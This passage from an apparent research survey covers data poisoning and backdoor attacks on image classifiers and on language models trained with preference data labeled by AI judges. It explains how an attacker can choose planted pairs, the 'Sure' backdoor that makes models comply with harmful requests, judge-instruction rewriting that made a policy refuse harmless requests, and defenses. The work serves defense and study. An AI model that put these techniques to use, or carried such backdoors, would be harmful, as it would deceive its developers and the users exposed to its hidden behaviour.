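Here f(p) and f(t) are the features of the poisoned picture and the target, b is the base picture, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The first term shrinks as the poisoned picture's features approach the airplane's, and the second shrinks as its pixels approach the frog's. A program repeatedly changes the pixels to bring the features closer to the airplane's, then moves the pixels part of the way back toward the frog's.

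A human labeler sees a frog in the altered picture and labels it "frog". An unpoisoned classifier would classify it as an airplane, so training has to move the decision boundary to put the picture on the frog side. The unaltered airplane photo is very close to the picture in feature space, so it can end up on the frog side too.

Clean-label attacks work best when the developer takes a trained network and retrains only its last layer. In a test with 1,800 training pictures of dogs and fish, adding one poisoned picture made the classifier mislabel the picture the attacker had targeted in all 1,099 trials. Accuracy on other pictures fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The last layer had 2,048 weights, more than the number of training pictures, so it could always fit the poisoned one.

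When the developer retrains every layer, a single poisoned picture fails. The early layers adjust until the poisoned picture's features match those of other frogs, while the target airplane's features stay about the same. Shafahi and colleagues overcame this by using 50 poisoned pictures made from different bases, each with a faint overlay of the target. About 60% of these attacks succeeded in getting a bird classified as a dog. Attacks to get an airplane classified as a frog succeeded for 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and 70% of the airplanes that the network had classified with the least confidence.

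In these experiments, the attacker has a copy of the developer's network. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* describes an attack that doesn't require one. Because features differ between networks, a poisoned picture whose features match the target's in one network may not match them in another. The attacker therefore makes several poisoned pictures that surround the target in the feature spaces of a group of stand-in networks. The paper proves that if the target's features are a weighted average of the poisoned pictures' features, any linear last layer that puts all the poisoned pictures in one class also puts the target in that class.

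*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) uses simulated training instead of collisions. It runs a few steps of training on the poisoned pictures, measures how close the target is to being misclassified, and adjusts the pictures to bring the target closer. It does this with many networks at different stages of training, so the result doesn't depend on any one network.

| Attack | What the developer trains | Poisoned pictures | Success rate |
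|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Last layer of a known network | 1 added to 1,800 | 100% |
| Shafahi and colleagues | All layers of a known, pretrained network | 50 | About 60% |
| *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks* | Last layer of an unknown network | 5 of 500 | Close to or above 50% for most networks |
| Huang and colleagues | All layers of a known, pretrained network | About 25 of 50,000 | 100% |
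| Huang and colleagues | A whole network from scratch | 500 of 50,000 | 40% to 90% |
| Huang and colleagues | Google's AutoML service, which hides its networks | 250 of 50,000 | Over 15% |

Feature collision did much worse in the harder settings. Its success rate never exceeded 50% against unknown networks, and it failed completely when Huang and colleagues tried it on networks trained from scratch. The surrounding attack also had almost no success when the developer retrained every layer, unless the attacker surrounded the target in several layers' feature spaces at once.

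### Backdoors with correct labels

In an image backdoor, the trigger is usually a small pattern that makes the classifier assign a chosen class to any image containing it. Tsipras and colleagues first reproduced an ordinary backdoor, which uses false labels, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images with 5,000 training examples in each of ten classes. About 75 mislabeled images with the trigger were enough to create the backdoor.

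They then added the trigger only to pictures that already belonged to the chosen class, and the attack mostly stopped working. Even with the trigger on 1,250 pictures, or 25% of the class, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. If a picture plainly shows a bird, the network can predict the label from the bird alone, so it learns little from the trigger.

The solution was to make the bird harder for the network to recognize. One method used an image generator to blend the picture slightly toward another class. A more effective one changed the pixels slightly to raise the error of a separately trained classifier. Tsipras and colleagues limited these changes so that every label they inspected still looked right. With 75 such pictures, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes. Larger changes made the attack stronger but the labels less plausible.

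Measurements during training support this explanation. The network's error on the poisoned pictures was low with the trigger present but stayed high when the team removed it, so the network was relying heavily on the trigger. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) found that an attacker can also succeed more often by choosing pictures that are naturally hard to classify.

A little random noise made the pictures harder to classify and the attack stronger, but a lot of noise made the attack fail. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that when noise has destroyed everything else in a picture, the model can fit the label with only a weak link between the trigger and the class. Such a link has little effect when the trigger appears on a clear picture of something else.

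According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label backdoors generally succeed less often and need more poisoned examples than backdoors with false labels.

### From one picture to two answers

In the image attacks, a person assigns the label and a network learns from it. The attacks work because a change too faint for a person to notice can greatly alter the network's features. With AI-labeled preferences, language models both assign the labels and learn from them, so a change to an answer that is too slight to affect the judge may also be too slight to affect what the policy learns, although no published experiment appears to have measured this. However, an attacker can test planted answers on a commercial judge thousands of times, which would be impractical with human labelers.

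Small changes are also harder to make in text than in images. Adjusting every pixel slightly leaves a picture of a frog looking like a frog, but adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of an answer. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2021) adapted feature collision to text classifiers by limiting changes in meaning and fluency instead of pixels. The attack program starts with a correctly labeled sentence and replaces words with synonyms to bring the sentence's features closer to those of a target sentence. Words can't change by tiny amounts, so the program can't simply follow a gradient as it can with pixels. Instead, it tries many substitutions, combines the sentences that come closest to the target, and repeats.

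A positive movie review will almost certainly stay positive if it is reworded without changing its meaning. Keeping the meaning is a much weaker safeguard for a preference label, because two answers can mean the same thing and still differ in clarity or tone. Swapping in a few synonyms could change a close verdict. Jian and Yang avoid this problem by altering an image in the prompt and leaving the text alone.

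The training signal is also different. A classifier learns which class a picture belongs to, so it may learn to identify a bird from the bird itself rather than from the trigger added to the picture. DPO trains a model on the difference between two answers, and the model may learn from any of the other differences between them instead of from the brand name in the planted answer.

Feature collision is a poor model for most attacks on preference data because it targets one known image, whereas an advertiser would want the policy to recommend Pellworth pans in answer to many different questions. The result about hard examples is more useful because it explains when a model learns the planted feature.

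### When quality explains the label

The hard-example result bears on the response author's tradeoff between winning the label and teaching the payload. If a planted answer is much better than its rival, its quality is enough to explain why it won, and the model may not learn to rely on the brand, just as the network did not learn to rely on the trigger when the picture was clearly a bird. This is an inference from the work on classifiers, and no published experiment appears to have tested it on text pairs labeled by a judge.

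A formula for a simple text classifier makes the inference more precise. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, consider a classifier that adds up a weight for each word or phrase. When it trains on a correctly labeled example, the push on the trigger phrase's weight is:

(number of times the phrase appears) × (1 − p)

Here p is the probability the classifier already gives to the correct label. If p is 99%, the example changes the phrase's weight only one-fiftieth as much as it would at 50%.

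The same formula applies to a reward model that scores an answer by adding one amount for quality and another for mentioning Pellworth. The count becomes the difference in mentions between the two answers, which is 1 if only the planted answer names the brand once. Suppose the brand's weight is still zero, and let s be the chance of winning that the reward model gives the planted answer on quality alone. A win then pushes the brand's weight up by 1 − s, and a loss pushes it down by s. With a win probability of q, the average push is:

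q(1 − s) − (1 − q)s = q − s

The planted answer has to win more often than the reward model expects from its quality. Winning most of the time is not enough.

The next table shows this calculation for 500 planted pairs. It assumes, as in an earlier example, that naming the brand cuts an evenly matched answer's chance of winning from 50% to 35%. "Half learned" means the reward model gives the difference in quality half as much weight, in log-odds, as the judge does. Positive numbers indicate a push toward the brand.

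| Chance of winning without the brand | Win probability with the brand | Quality not yet learned | Quality half learned | Quality fully learned | Half learned, losing pairs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | −75 | −75 | −75 | +88 |
| 80% | 68% | +91 | +8 | −59 | +114 |
| 95% | 91% | +205 | +49 | −20 | +85 |
| 99% | 98% | +241 | +36 | −4 | +45 |

At the start of training, the reward model can't tell good answers from bad ones, so it learns the most about the brand from the best planted answers. Once it has half learned to judge quality, an answer that would win 95% of the time without the brand helps the attacker more than one that would win 99% of the time. If the developer discards losing pairs, the best choice in the table is an answer that would win only 80% of the time.

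When the reward model has learned to assess quality as well as the judge does, every planted pair trains it to score the brand lower. This is because the judge slightly penalizes the advertising, and the reward model learns this penalty. If the brand had no effect on the judge's preferences, the numbers in that column would be zero.

The reward model keeps learning about quality from the honest pairs in the dataset, so training should move it from the "not yet learned" column toward the "fully learned" one. How far it moves would depend on the dataset and the model. A real reward model also has no separate weights for quality and brand, so the table shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

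The image attacks used poisoned pictures that were easy for a person to label but hard for the network to classify. The closest equivalent in preference data might be a pair that is easy for a strong judge but hard for the model in training. Suppose the planted answer solves a difficult problem correctly and the rival makes a subtle mistake. A strong judge may pick the right answer 95% of the time without the brand and 91% with it, while a small reward model can't tell which answer is right. The push would stay at about 205, as in the "not yet learned" column, even after the reward model had learned to recognize ordinary good answers.

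An attacker with access to the same judge could also test evenly matched pairs beforehand and keep only those that the planted answer wins. At a win probability of 35%, finding 500 such pairs would take about 1,430 attempts. If the judge gave the same verdicts in the real labeling run, and the reward model still scored the answers equally, the push would be 250, higher than anything in the table. But the attacker would need to know the rival answers and the judge's instructions, and some pairs would pass only because the planted answer was slightly better in a way that the reward model could also learn.

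### Evidence from text models

Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, tested the hard-example principle on text. Their attacker trains a stand-in classifier and adds the trigger to the correctly labeled texts whose labels it gives the lowest probability. Across four kinds of trigger, three datasets and four types of classifier, this generally worked better than choosing texts at random or close to the classifier's decision boundary. Accuracy on text without the trigger fell little or not at all. The principle therefore holds for text, at least when the model is learning to assign classes.

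Wan and colleagues poisoned instruction-tuning data so that a language model would treat any text mentioning James Bond as positive. For the clean-label version, they searched for texts labeled positive that mentioned the name often but that another model rated as negative. They removed the wrongly labeled texts by hand, and many of the rest were only marginally positive. The false-label version used negative texts labeled as positive. The training data came from ten tasks with about 500 examples each.

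They then gave the trained model negative texts about James Bond from 13 new tasks and counted how many it classified as positive.

| Poisoned examples | Labels | Negative texts classified as positive |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | False | 92.8% |
| 100 | Correct | 55.6% |
| 200 | Correct | 71.6% |
| 400 | Correct | 77.6% |

Correct labels made the attack weaker, and even four times as many examples didn't make up the difference. Still, 100 correctly labeled examples changed the model's answers on more than half of the test texts, including texts from tasks it had never trained on. For a smaller model, with 770 million parameters, the share was only 24.8%.

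This experiment fits the hard-example principle but doesn't test it, because Wan and colleagues compared their chosen texts with random ones only with false labels, not in the clean-label version. In that comparison, the chosen texts worked better on new tasks about toxic language (70.7% against 37.7%) but worse on new tasks about sentiment (69.2% against 83.8%).

In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) planted a backdoor using answers with no harmful content. They added a trigger word to harmful requests and paired each one with the single-word answer "Sure". They mixed these examples with an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, and a larger set of ordinary instructions. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on this mix.

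About 50 poisoned examples were enough to make the models answer "Sure" to nearly every new harmful request that contained the trigger, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 10,000. The Llama models often went on to give harmful instructions, in up to about 80% of cases. GPT-3.5 stopped after "Sure" and gave almost none. When all the training requests were harmless, the backdoor needed about 150 examples. The smaller Llama model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of requests with the trigger, compared with about 5% without it.

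The low threshold is consistent with the hard-example principle. Both the requests answered with "Sure" and those answered with refusals were harmful, so the trigger was the only consistent difference between them.

The threshold doesn't carry over directly to preference data. Tan and colleagues call their attack "benign-label" to distinguish it from clean-label attacks, because the attacker replaces the answer with a harmless-looking one. Fine-tuning also involves no judge. A judge would probably prefer a refusal to "Sure" on a harmful request, and any real answer to "Sure" on an ordinary one. If "Sure" won 10% of the time, the attacker would need 500 pairs to get 50 wins, and the other 450 pairs would train the model away from "Sure".

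## Has poisoning without label control been shown to work on preference training?

This has been shown only in part. In a complete experiment, an attacker would plant text, a live judge would label it, and a developer would train a policy on those labels. None of the six studies in this section does all three. Four train policies on planted pairs, but the researchers chose the labels. Ding and colleagues train policies on a live judge's labels, but their attacker edits the judge's instructions and plants nothing in the data. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BADJUDGE*, plant text in training data, but the model they poison is the judge itself.

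### Correct labels on altered images

Jian and Yang come closest to a clean-label attack on a policy. One of their attacks makes a model call red traffic lights green. The attacker collects photos of green lights and asks the developer's starting model what color the light is. An answer that correctly says "green" becomes the chosen response. The rejected response is an answer that the same model gave to a photo of a red light, so it is wrong for the green one. The attacker then alters the pixels of the green-light photos too slightly for a person to notice and leaves the text and the label unchanged.

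The attacker chooses the changes by gradient alignment. They first take ordinary photos of red lights and measure how strongly the model prefers the correct answer:

margin = average of [ score(correct answer) − score(attacker's answer) ]

An answer's score is its log-probability per token. If training pushes the margin below zero, the model prefers to call red lights green. A program adjusts the pixels of the green-light photos to make this quantity as large as possible:

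alignment = (g_target · g_poison) / (‖g_target‖ ‖g_poison‖)

Here g_target is the gradient of the margin and g_poison is the gradient of the DPO loss on the poisoned pairs. When the two point in similar directions, a training step that teaches the model to call green lights green also makes it more likely to call red lights green. Simulating a whole training run after every change would take too much computation, so the program considers only the first step. The attacker then keeps the altered pairs that should lower the margin most.

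Jian and Yang prove that this can reverse the model's preference, but their proof assumes plain gradient descent, and their experiments used the AdamW optimizer. The proof therefore explains the attack but doesn't guarantee that it works with AdamW.

They mixed the poisoned pairs with 12,283 clean ones, so a poisoning rate of 2% means about 246 pairs and 5% means about 614. After two passes of DPO, they tested the model on 200 new, unaltered photos per task. The table gives the share of photos for which Qwen3-VL-2B gave the attacker's answer.

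| Attack | Trump identified as Biden (2% poisoned) | Red car called blue (5%) | Red light called green (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Random changes to the pixels | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Aligned changes, pairs picked at random | 74.2% | 59.5% | 91.8% |
| Aligned changes, best pairs picked | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| False labels on unaltered photos | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |
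| Feature collision | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |

The aligned photos, though correctly labeled, worked about as well as false labels on all three tasks. In contrast, clean-label attacks on text classifiers were clearly weaker than attacks with false labels. Feature collision, the older clean-label method, hardly worked.

The attack can cause more than simple mistakes about what a photo shows. In another test, it made Qwen3-VL-2B describe junk food as healthy for 97.0% of photos at a poisoning rate of 2%. At the same rate, InternVL3.5-8B, a model from a different family, did so for 48.5% of photos.

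These results assume that the attacker has the weights of the developer's starting model, which is realistic only if the developer starts from an open model and the attacker guesses which one. When Jian and Yang made the alterations using Qwen3-VL-2B and poisoned three other models with them, the success rate ranged from 12.5% to 59.0%. This is much lower than when the attacker has the weights, but the same pairs with unaltered photos gave at most 0.5%.

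Compressing the poisoned photos as JPEGs before training largely stopped the car attack, but the other two attacks still worked when the attacker supplied enough pairs. Filters that look for unusual images did little better than chance. The best one flagged 10% of the images and caught 12.9% of the poisoned ones.

Jian and Yang labeled the poisoned pairs themselves, according to what the photos showed, without using an AI judge. A judge that can read images would probably have chosen the same labels, since naming the color of a traffic light is easy. If it mislabeled one pair in 20, the attacker's net yield would fall by only a tenth. But the altered pixels might also affect the judge, since it would be a vision model too. Jian and Yang had GPT-6-luna check whether the altered photos kept their meaning, but they didn't ask it to choose between the two answers. They did use a reward model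 to label 5,172 of the clean pairs by picking the best and worst of five descriptions, so a similar step for the poisoned pairs would have been a small addition.

### Brand names in the chosen answer

Two studies of text are close to the Pellworth example. Baumgärtner and colleagues used the language model PaLM 2 to write answers that resembled a dataset's preferred answers but praised or criticized a target such as Coca Cola. They added 2,000 labeled pairs to about 44,000 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 3,500 to about 349,000 from Reddit. They also planted answers in the fine-tuning data, where no judge is involved.

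The policy, a model with 11 billion parameters, then wrote 32 answers to each prompt and trained on the ones the poisoned reward model scored highest. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded for 18 of the 24 combinations of dataset, target and opinion. An attack counted as successful if the share of answers expressing the planted opinion grew and was at least 10% by the end. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. With the Anthropic data, the policy praised the target in at least 95% of its answers for all six targets, even when the question was unrelated to the target.

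The attacker supplied every label, and Baumgärtner and colleagues explicitly excluded RLAIF from the study. But they tested their clean reward models on all three types of planted pair, so we can use their figures to estimate how many of those labels an honest AI labeler would have assigned.

| Planted label | Anthropic: pairs added | Clean reward model agrees | Reddit: pairs added | Clean reward model agrees |
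|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted answer beats the dataset's rejected answer | 1,000 | 57.7% | 2,000 | 79.9% |
| Planted answer beats one with the opposite opinion | 500 | 49.7% | 750 | 49.3% |
| Dataset's rejected answer beats one with the opposite opinion | 500 | 42.3% | 750 | 20.1% |
| All | 2,000 | 52% | 3,500 | 61% |

If the clean reward model had labeled the Anthropic pairs, about 1,037 would have received the label the attacker wanted and 963 the opposite, a net yield of 74 instead of 2,000. The net yield would also have differed greatly between the two opinions, with about 380 pairs in the attacker's favor for praise and about 230 against for criticism. An attacker who depended on a judge would do better to leave out the pairs with opposite opinions and use only the type in the first row.

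It is uncertain whether such a small net yield would have been enough. With one exception, the attack succeeded only when the poisoned reward model preferred the planted answer to the dataset's own preferred answer at least 82.8% of the time. Planting answers in the fine-tuning data alone also looks insufficient. When the team used the clean reward model to choose among the poisoned policy's answers, it picked few that mentioned the target unless most of the answers did.

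Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, ran a simpler version on many more models. They took pairs from an Anthropic preference dataset and had GPT-4o-mini work a mention of Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration into the answer that people had preferred, changing as little else as possible. They also added an ordinary question to the end of the prompt as a trigger. They poisoned 3% of the data this way and trained 22 models with DPO.

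The effect varied widely between models. Averaged over the four names, the trigger raised the share of answers that contained the name by 81.9 percentage points in Qwen1.5 14B, 42.5 in Llama 3 8B and 0.7 in Yi-1.5 9B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others. The trigger mattered just as much. For Tesla on Llama 3 8B, the closing question raised the share by 5.6 points, while a short phrase unrelated to the conversation raised it by 93.6. Without the trigger, most of the poisoned models named the target about as often as clean models did.

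This is good evidence that an attacker can plant a backdoor without marking the worse response as chosen. Both responses shared the trigger, and the chosen one was an answer that people had preferred, with a name added. However, Fu and colleagues kept the old label after editing the answer and didn't check whether people still preferred it.

Figures from Baumgärtner and colleagues give a rough idea of how often a labeler would prefer the planted answer. On their Anthropic data, the clean reward model scored the dataset's preferred answers above the rejected ones 71.8% of the time, but this fell to 57.7% for the planted versions of those answers. If a judge treated the answers in PoisonBench the same way, every 1,000 planted pairs would give 577 labels for the planted answer and 423 against, a net of 154. To get the same initial push as poisoning 3% of the data with guaranteed labels, the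 attacker would have to poison about a fifth of it. A current judge might penalize the added name more or less than this small reward model did, and GPT-4o-mini may have edited the answers more skillfully than PaLM 2.

### A preference learned but seldom expressed

Even a guaranteed label doesn't always change what the policy writes. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the models learned the planted preference almost perfectly, but success rates were only 30% for Pythia 2.8B and 7% for Qwen2.5 7B.

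In each poisoned pair, the chosen answer expressed a negative view of AI, and the rejected one gave similar information without that view. Before DPO, Pythia assigned the negative answer a higher probability in 6.5% of these pairs, and Qwen in 1.3%. After DPO, these figures rose to 98.7% and 99.6%. On new prompts about AI, though, most of the models' answers still expressed no negative view.

A made-up case shows how both can be true. Suppose the log-probability of the negative answer rises from −120 to −118 while that of the neutral answer falls from −115 to −125. The model now prefers the negative answer by a wide margin. But −118 is still very low, so the model may write a third answer that isn't in the pair. This fits the paper's suggested explanation for the low success rates, but the paper didn't test that explanation and ran each configuration only once.

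The result bears on the tradeoff between winning a label and teaching the payload, because these pairs should have taught the payload about as directly as a pair can. The two answers in each pair gave similar information, so quality could hardly have explained the label. Even so, poisoning 10% of the data had little effect. The paper's backdoors worked at least 82% of the time when placed in supervised fine-tuning data, though with other models and tasks.

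The researchers chose these labels too, and a judge would probably have reversed many of them. When two answers give similar information, ordinary helpfulness instructions favor the one without an opinion that the user didn't ask for.

Fu and colleagues also used DPO and got much higher rates from several models with less poisoned data. Their trigger was a fixed sentence instead of a topic, and their payload was a single name instead of an attitude. Either may be easier to learn, but the models also differed, so comparing the two studies can't show which difference mattered.

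### When the victim is the judge

If a developer trains a judge on public data, an attacker might also poison that data to teach the judge to reward a trigger, and later plant answers containing the trigger. Tong and colleagues tested the first step on a Mistral 7B judge that scores answers from 1 to 5.

They compared three levels of access, each with 10% of the judge's training data poisoned. With the least access, the attacker adds the trigger only to answers that already have the top score, so no labels change. With partial access, the attacker adds the trigger to random answers and changes their scores to the top one. With full access, the attacker does the same but chooses only answers that had lower scores. The table shows how much the attack raised the share of triggered answers that got the top score.

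| Access | Rare word as trigger | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least, labels unchanged | +1.3 points | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | +25.0 | +71.2 | +10.0 |
| Full | +93.8 | +57.5 | +82.5 |

The test used 80 questions, so the rise of 1.3 points amounts to one answer. The rare word raised the average score from 1.3 to 2.3, but the other two triggers slightly lowered it. A judge that compares two answers was somewhat easier to influence. With unchanged labels, the share of comparisons won by the attacker's model rose from 18.8% to 31.2%, or ten more wins out of 80. With full access, it rose from 22.5% to 95.0%.

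This pattern fits the hard-example principle from image classifiers, since an excellent answer's quality already explains its top score. When the attacker has full access, only the trigger explains a mediocre answer's top score. Tong and colleagues didn't try the clean-label remedy of picking top-scoring answers whose quality is hard for the judge to recognize.

For an attacker without label control, then, poisoning the judge looks less promising than exploiting its existing biases and other weaknesses. The study also measures only the judge's scores, not what a policy would learn from them.

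### Do a judge's errors reach the policy?

Ding and colleagues supply the other half of the chain with an attack that rewrites the judge's instructions. The judge then makes more errors on one kind of data, called the target, but does as well as before on the benchmark the developer uses to check it.

A program searches for such instructions by asking a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to correct the judge's mistakes. Some are real mistakes on benchmark pairs, but others are correct verdicts on target pairs that the program presents as mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 tries to fix both, so it writes instructions that sound sensible but lead the judge to wrong verdicts on the target pairs. Among the candidates that do at least as well as the original instructions on a held-out part of the benchmark, the program picks the one with the lowest accuracy on the target pairs. In blind comparisons, people and two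 AI judges generally preferred the new instructions to the originals.

The judge, Qwen3-14B, lost between 4.6 and 27.9 percentage points of accuracy on the target data, while its benchmark accuracy either rose or fell by less than a point. The largest loss was on a harmlessness dataset, where accuracy dropped from 82.6% to 54.7%, not far above guessing.

The team then had Qwen3-14B label 20,000 pairs from each dataset, once with the original instructions and once with the rewritten ones, and trained separate policies on each set of labels with DPO. They did this in the two settings where target accuracy had fallen by 9.5 and 7.1 points, but not in the one where it had fallen by 27.9. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V3 preferred answers from an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on the rewritten instructions' labels over answers from its counterpart trained on the original labels. A rate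 of 50% would mean no difference.

| Training data | Test prompts | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Benchmark | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| Target | Target | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Both | Benchmark | 39.7% | 23.9% |
| Both | Target | 43.0% | 34.1% |

The policies trained on biased labels did worse in every case. In one example, the rewritten instructions favored short answers, and the policy began giving one-word replies where a brief explanation would have helped. In another, the instructions treated not engaging as the safest choice, and the policy refused harmless requests.

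The lowest figure, 23.9%, comes from benchmark prompts, although the judge's accuracy on that benchmark had risen from 67.4% to 69.1%. The number of errors is therefore a poor measure of the damage. A judge can make slightly fewer errors than before, but if the new errors all favor the same kind of answer, the policy will learn to write that kind of answer. This is encouraging for an attacker who plants answers, because the labels they win would also all favor one kind of answer.

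Ding and colleagues also tried three ways to restore the judge's accuracy. They gave it two or four correctly judged examples, took a majority vote of three different judges, or accepted new instructions only if accuracy also held up on a second benchmark. The table shows how many points of target accuracy each method did not restore.

| Target data | No mitigation | Examples | Majority vote | Second benchmark |
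|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world questions | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| Harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

The second benchmark helped most on three of the datasets but did not improve the worst case. The majority vote was weak because all three judges read the same rewritten instructions and tended to make the same errors.

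In these experiments, the attacker changed the criteria for all the pairs. An attacker who plants answers can affect the labels only on their own pairs, perhaps 1% to 5% of the data. The policy results show that a judge's consistent errors carry through DPO into the trained policy, but not how few errors would be enough to affect it.

### The untested link

None of these six studies trained a policy on planted pairs labeled with a judge's actual verdicts, including those that went against the attacker. In the four experiments with planted pairs, every label went the way the researchers intended, as did the simulated votes that Hillel and colleagues used for poisoned prompts.

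Multiplying an attack's success rate by a win probability wouldn't fill this gap. The success rate may not fall in proportion to the net yield, and the threshold Baumgärtner and colleagues found suggests that a weak signal may have almost no effect. The pairs the attacker wins also wouldn't be a random sample. A judge would tend to choose the planted answers that are best in other ways, and if the hard-example principle holds for preference data, these teach the payload least. It would tend to reject the answers in which the payload is most obvious, and those rejections might be the most effective at training the policy to avoid the payload.

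Someone could easily run the missing experiment by sending the edited pairs from PoisonBench to a current judge, keeping whatever labels it returned, and retraining the same models. With a win probability near 58%, as estimated above, the attack might still work on the most vulnerable models, but a judge slightly more biased against advertising would make it backfire. Jian and Yang's altered photos would be more likely to work in the same test, because the judge only has to recognize a green light.

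## Which checks would catch it, and which would not?

Nobody has measured how well any defense stops this attack, because nobody has run the whole attack. Researchers have tested most of the likely checks against something else, such as flipped labels, altered images or hidden instructions to a judge. How well those results apply here depends largely on whether the judge was right to pick the planted answer. A better judge or a careful reader can catch a mistaken label but will confirm a correct one, so when the label is correct, only the text and its origin are left to check.

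### Asking the same judge again

The cheapest check is to run the same judge again, which adds one call per pair. Al Masoud and colleagues list consistency between runs among the ways to validate a judge. A rerun would expose many forged labels, since the judge never assigned them. It does little against planted text, because the good explanation or hidden note that won the first verdict is still there for the second.

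Dropping the pairs on which two runs disagree doesn't reduce the attacker's net yield, for the same reason that dropping order-dependent pairs doesn't. If the judge picks a planted answer 90% of the time, two runs will agree on the planted answer in 81 of 100 pairs and on the other answer in 1, for a net yield of 80. A single run picks the planted answer in 90 pairs and the other answer in 10, which is also a net yield of 80.

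Agreement statistics for the whole dataset are too coarse to help. If an attacker plants 500 pairs among 260,000, reversing the verdicts on all 500 would change the overall agreement rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

### Training methods built for flipped labels

Some training methods tolerate false labels. The modified DPO of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues treats every label as equally likely to be wrong, so it can't single out planted pairs. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, assume instead that an attacker chose which labels to flip. Their method relies on the fixed shift that a flip causes in a log-linear policy, which a developer can compute before training:

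impact = β ‖features(chosen) − features(rejected)‖

The first version, Trim-K, deletes the K pairs with the largest impact, where K is the most flips the developer expects. The second, Soft-Trim-K, keeps those pairs but gives the pair ranked r a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ), so the highest-ranked pairs count least. A small τ nearly deletes them, while a large one makes the method close to ordinary DPO. Both versions limit the damage that the most dangerous flips could do. They aren't designed to identify the flipped labels, because swapping the winner and the loser doesn't change a pair's impact.

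For Trim-K, Yang and colleagues prove that no set of up to K flips can move the training update further from the clean one than:

(bias from deleting honest pairs) + Kδ/(N − K)

N is the number of pairs, and δ is the largest impact among the remaining pairs. The proof covers only log-linear policies. The guarantee for the trained policy also assumes that training stays within a bounded region around its starting point. If the attacker flips more than K labels, the guarantee no longer holds.

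The main test used 160,000 comparisons from Reddit with 30% of the labels flipped. When the flipped labels were on the highest-impact pairs, Trim-K cut the distance between the trained policy and a clean one from 0.155 to 0.018, and Soft-Trim-K cut it to 0.064. Against a targeted attack, with a penalty added for moving away from the starting policy, trimming reduced the distance only from 0.130 to 0.118. When the attacker flipped fewer labels, the harm from losing honest data could outweigh the benefit of trimming.

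The paper doesn't consider added pairs, but part of the argument extends to them. A pair's own contribution to the DPO update can't exceed its impact, and equals half its impact at the start of training. So if an attacker adds at most K pairs, the ones that survive trimming contribute at most Kδ/(N − K) in total, whoever assigned the labels.

In practice this gives little protection. Two answers that differ only by a sentence about Pellworth pans have similar features, so the pair has a low impact and stays in the data. Trimming is more likely to remove pairs with very different answers, including the contrasts between strong and weak models that Olmo 3's recipe depends on. It also doesn't distinguish merited labels from mistaken ones.

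### A second opinion

A different judge can expose a mistaken label if it doesn't share the first judge's error. Suppose three judges read each planted pair, and each picks the planted answer with the same probability. In the table, "independent" means their errors are unrelated. "Shared" means the three act as a single judge on 56% of pairs and decide independently on the rest. This produces an error correlation of 0.56, the value Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*.

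| Planted answer | One judge picks it | Majority, independent | Majority, shared | All three, independent | All three, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and seldom fools a judge | 20% | 10% | 16% | 1% | 12% |
| Wrong, but usually fools a judge | 60% | 65% | 62% | 22% | 43% |
| Better than its rival | 90% | 97% | 93% | 73% | 82% |

In the first row, a majority vote among independent judges halves the attacker's wins, and requiring unanimity nearly eliminates them. Most of this benefit disappears if the judges share errors. In the second row, majority voting helps the attacker because it amplifies whichever verdict is more common. Out of 500 planted pairs, the net yield rises from 100 with one judge to 148 with three independent judges. For merited labels, it rises from 400 to 472.

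A panel of judges works better when the attacker has tuned the text to only one of them. On a panel of three, if the text fools that judge 80% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time, independently, it fools a majority only about 30% of the time. An attacker who knows which judges are on the panel could tune the text to all of them.

The three frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were each right on 91% to 93% of RewardBench pairs, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using frontier models from different providers didn't make the errors less correlated. The correlation was 0.42 across providers, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. Errors were much less correlated between frontier and small open models, at 0.07.

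A standard formula converts such correlations into an effective number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation. For the three frontier judges, the formula gives 1.4. Adding five open models to a panel of six frontier models raised the figure from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than the three frontier judges' majority vote (91.5% against 93.3%). Small open models can also be the easiest to fool, as Qwen3.5-4B was with notes to the evaluator.

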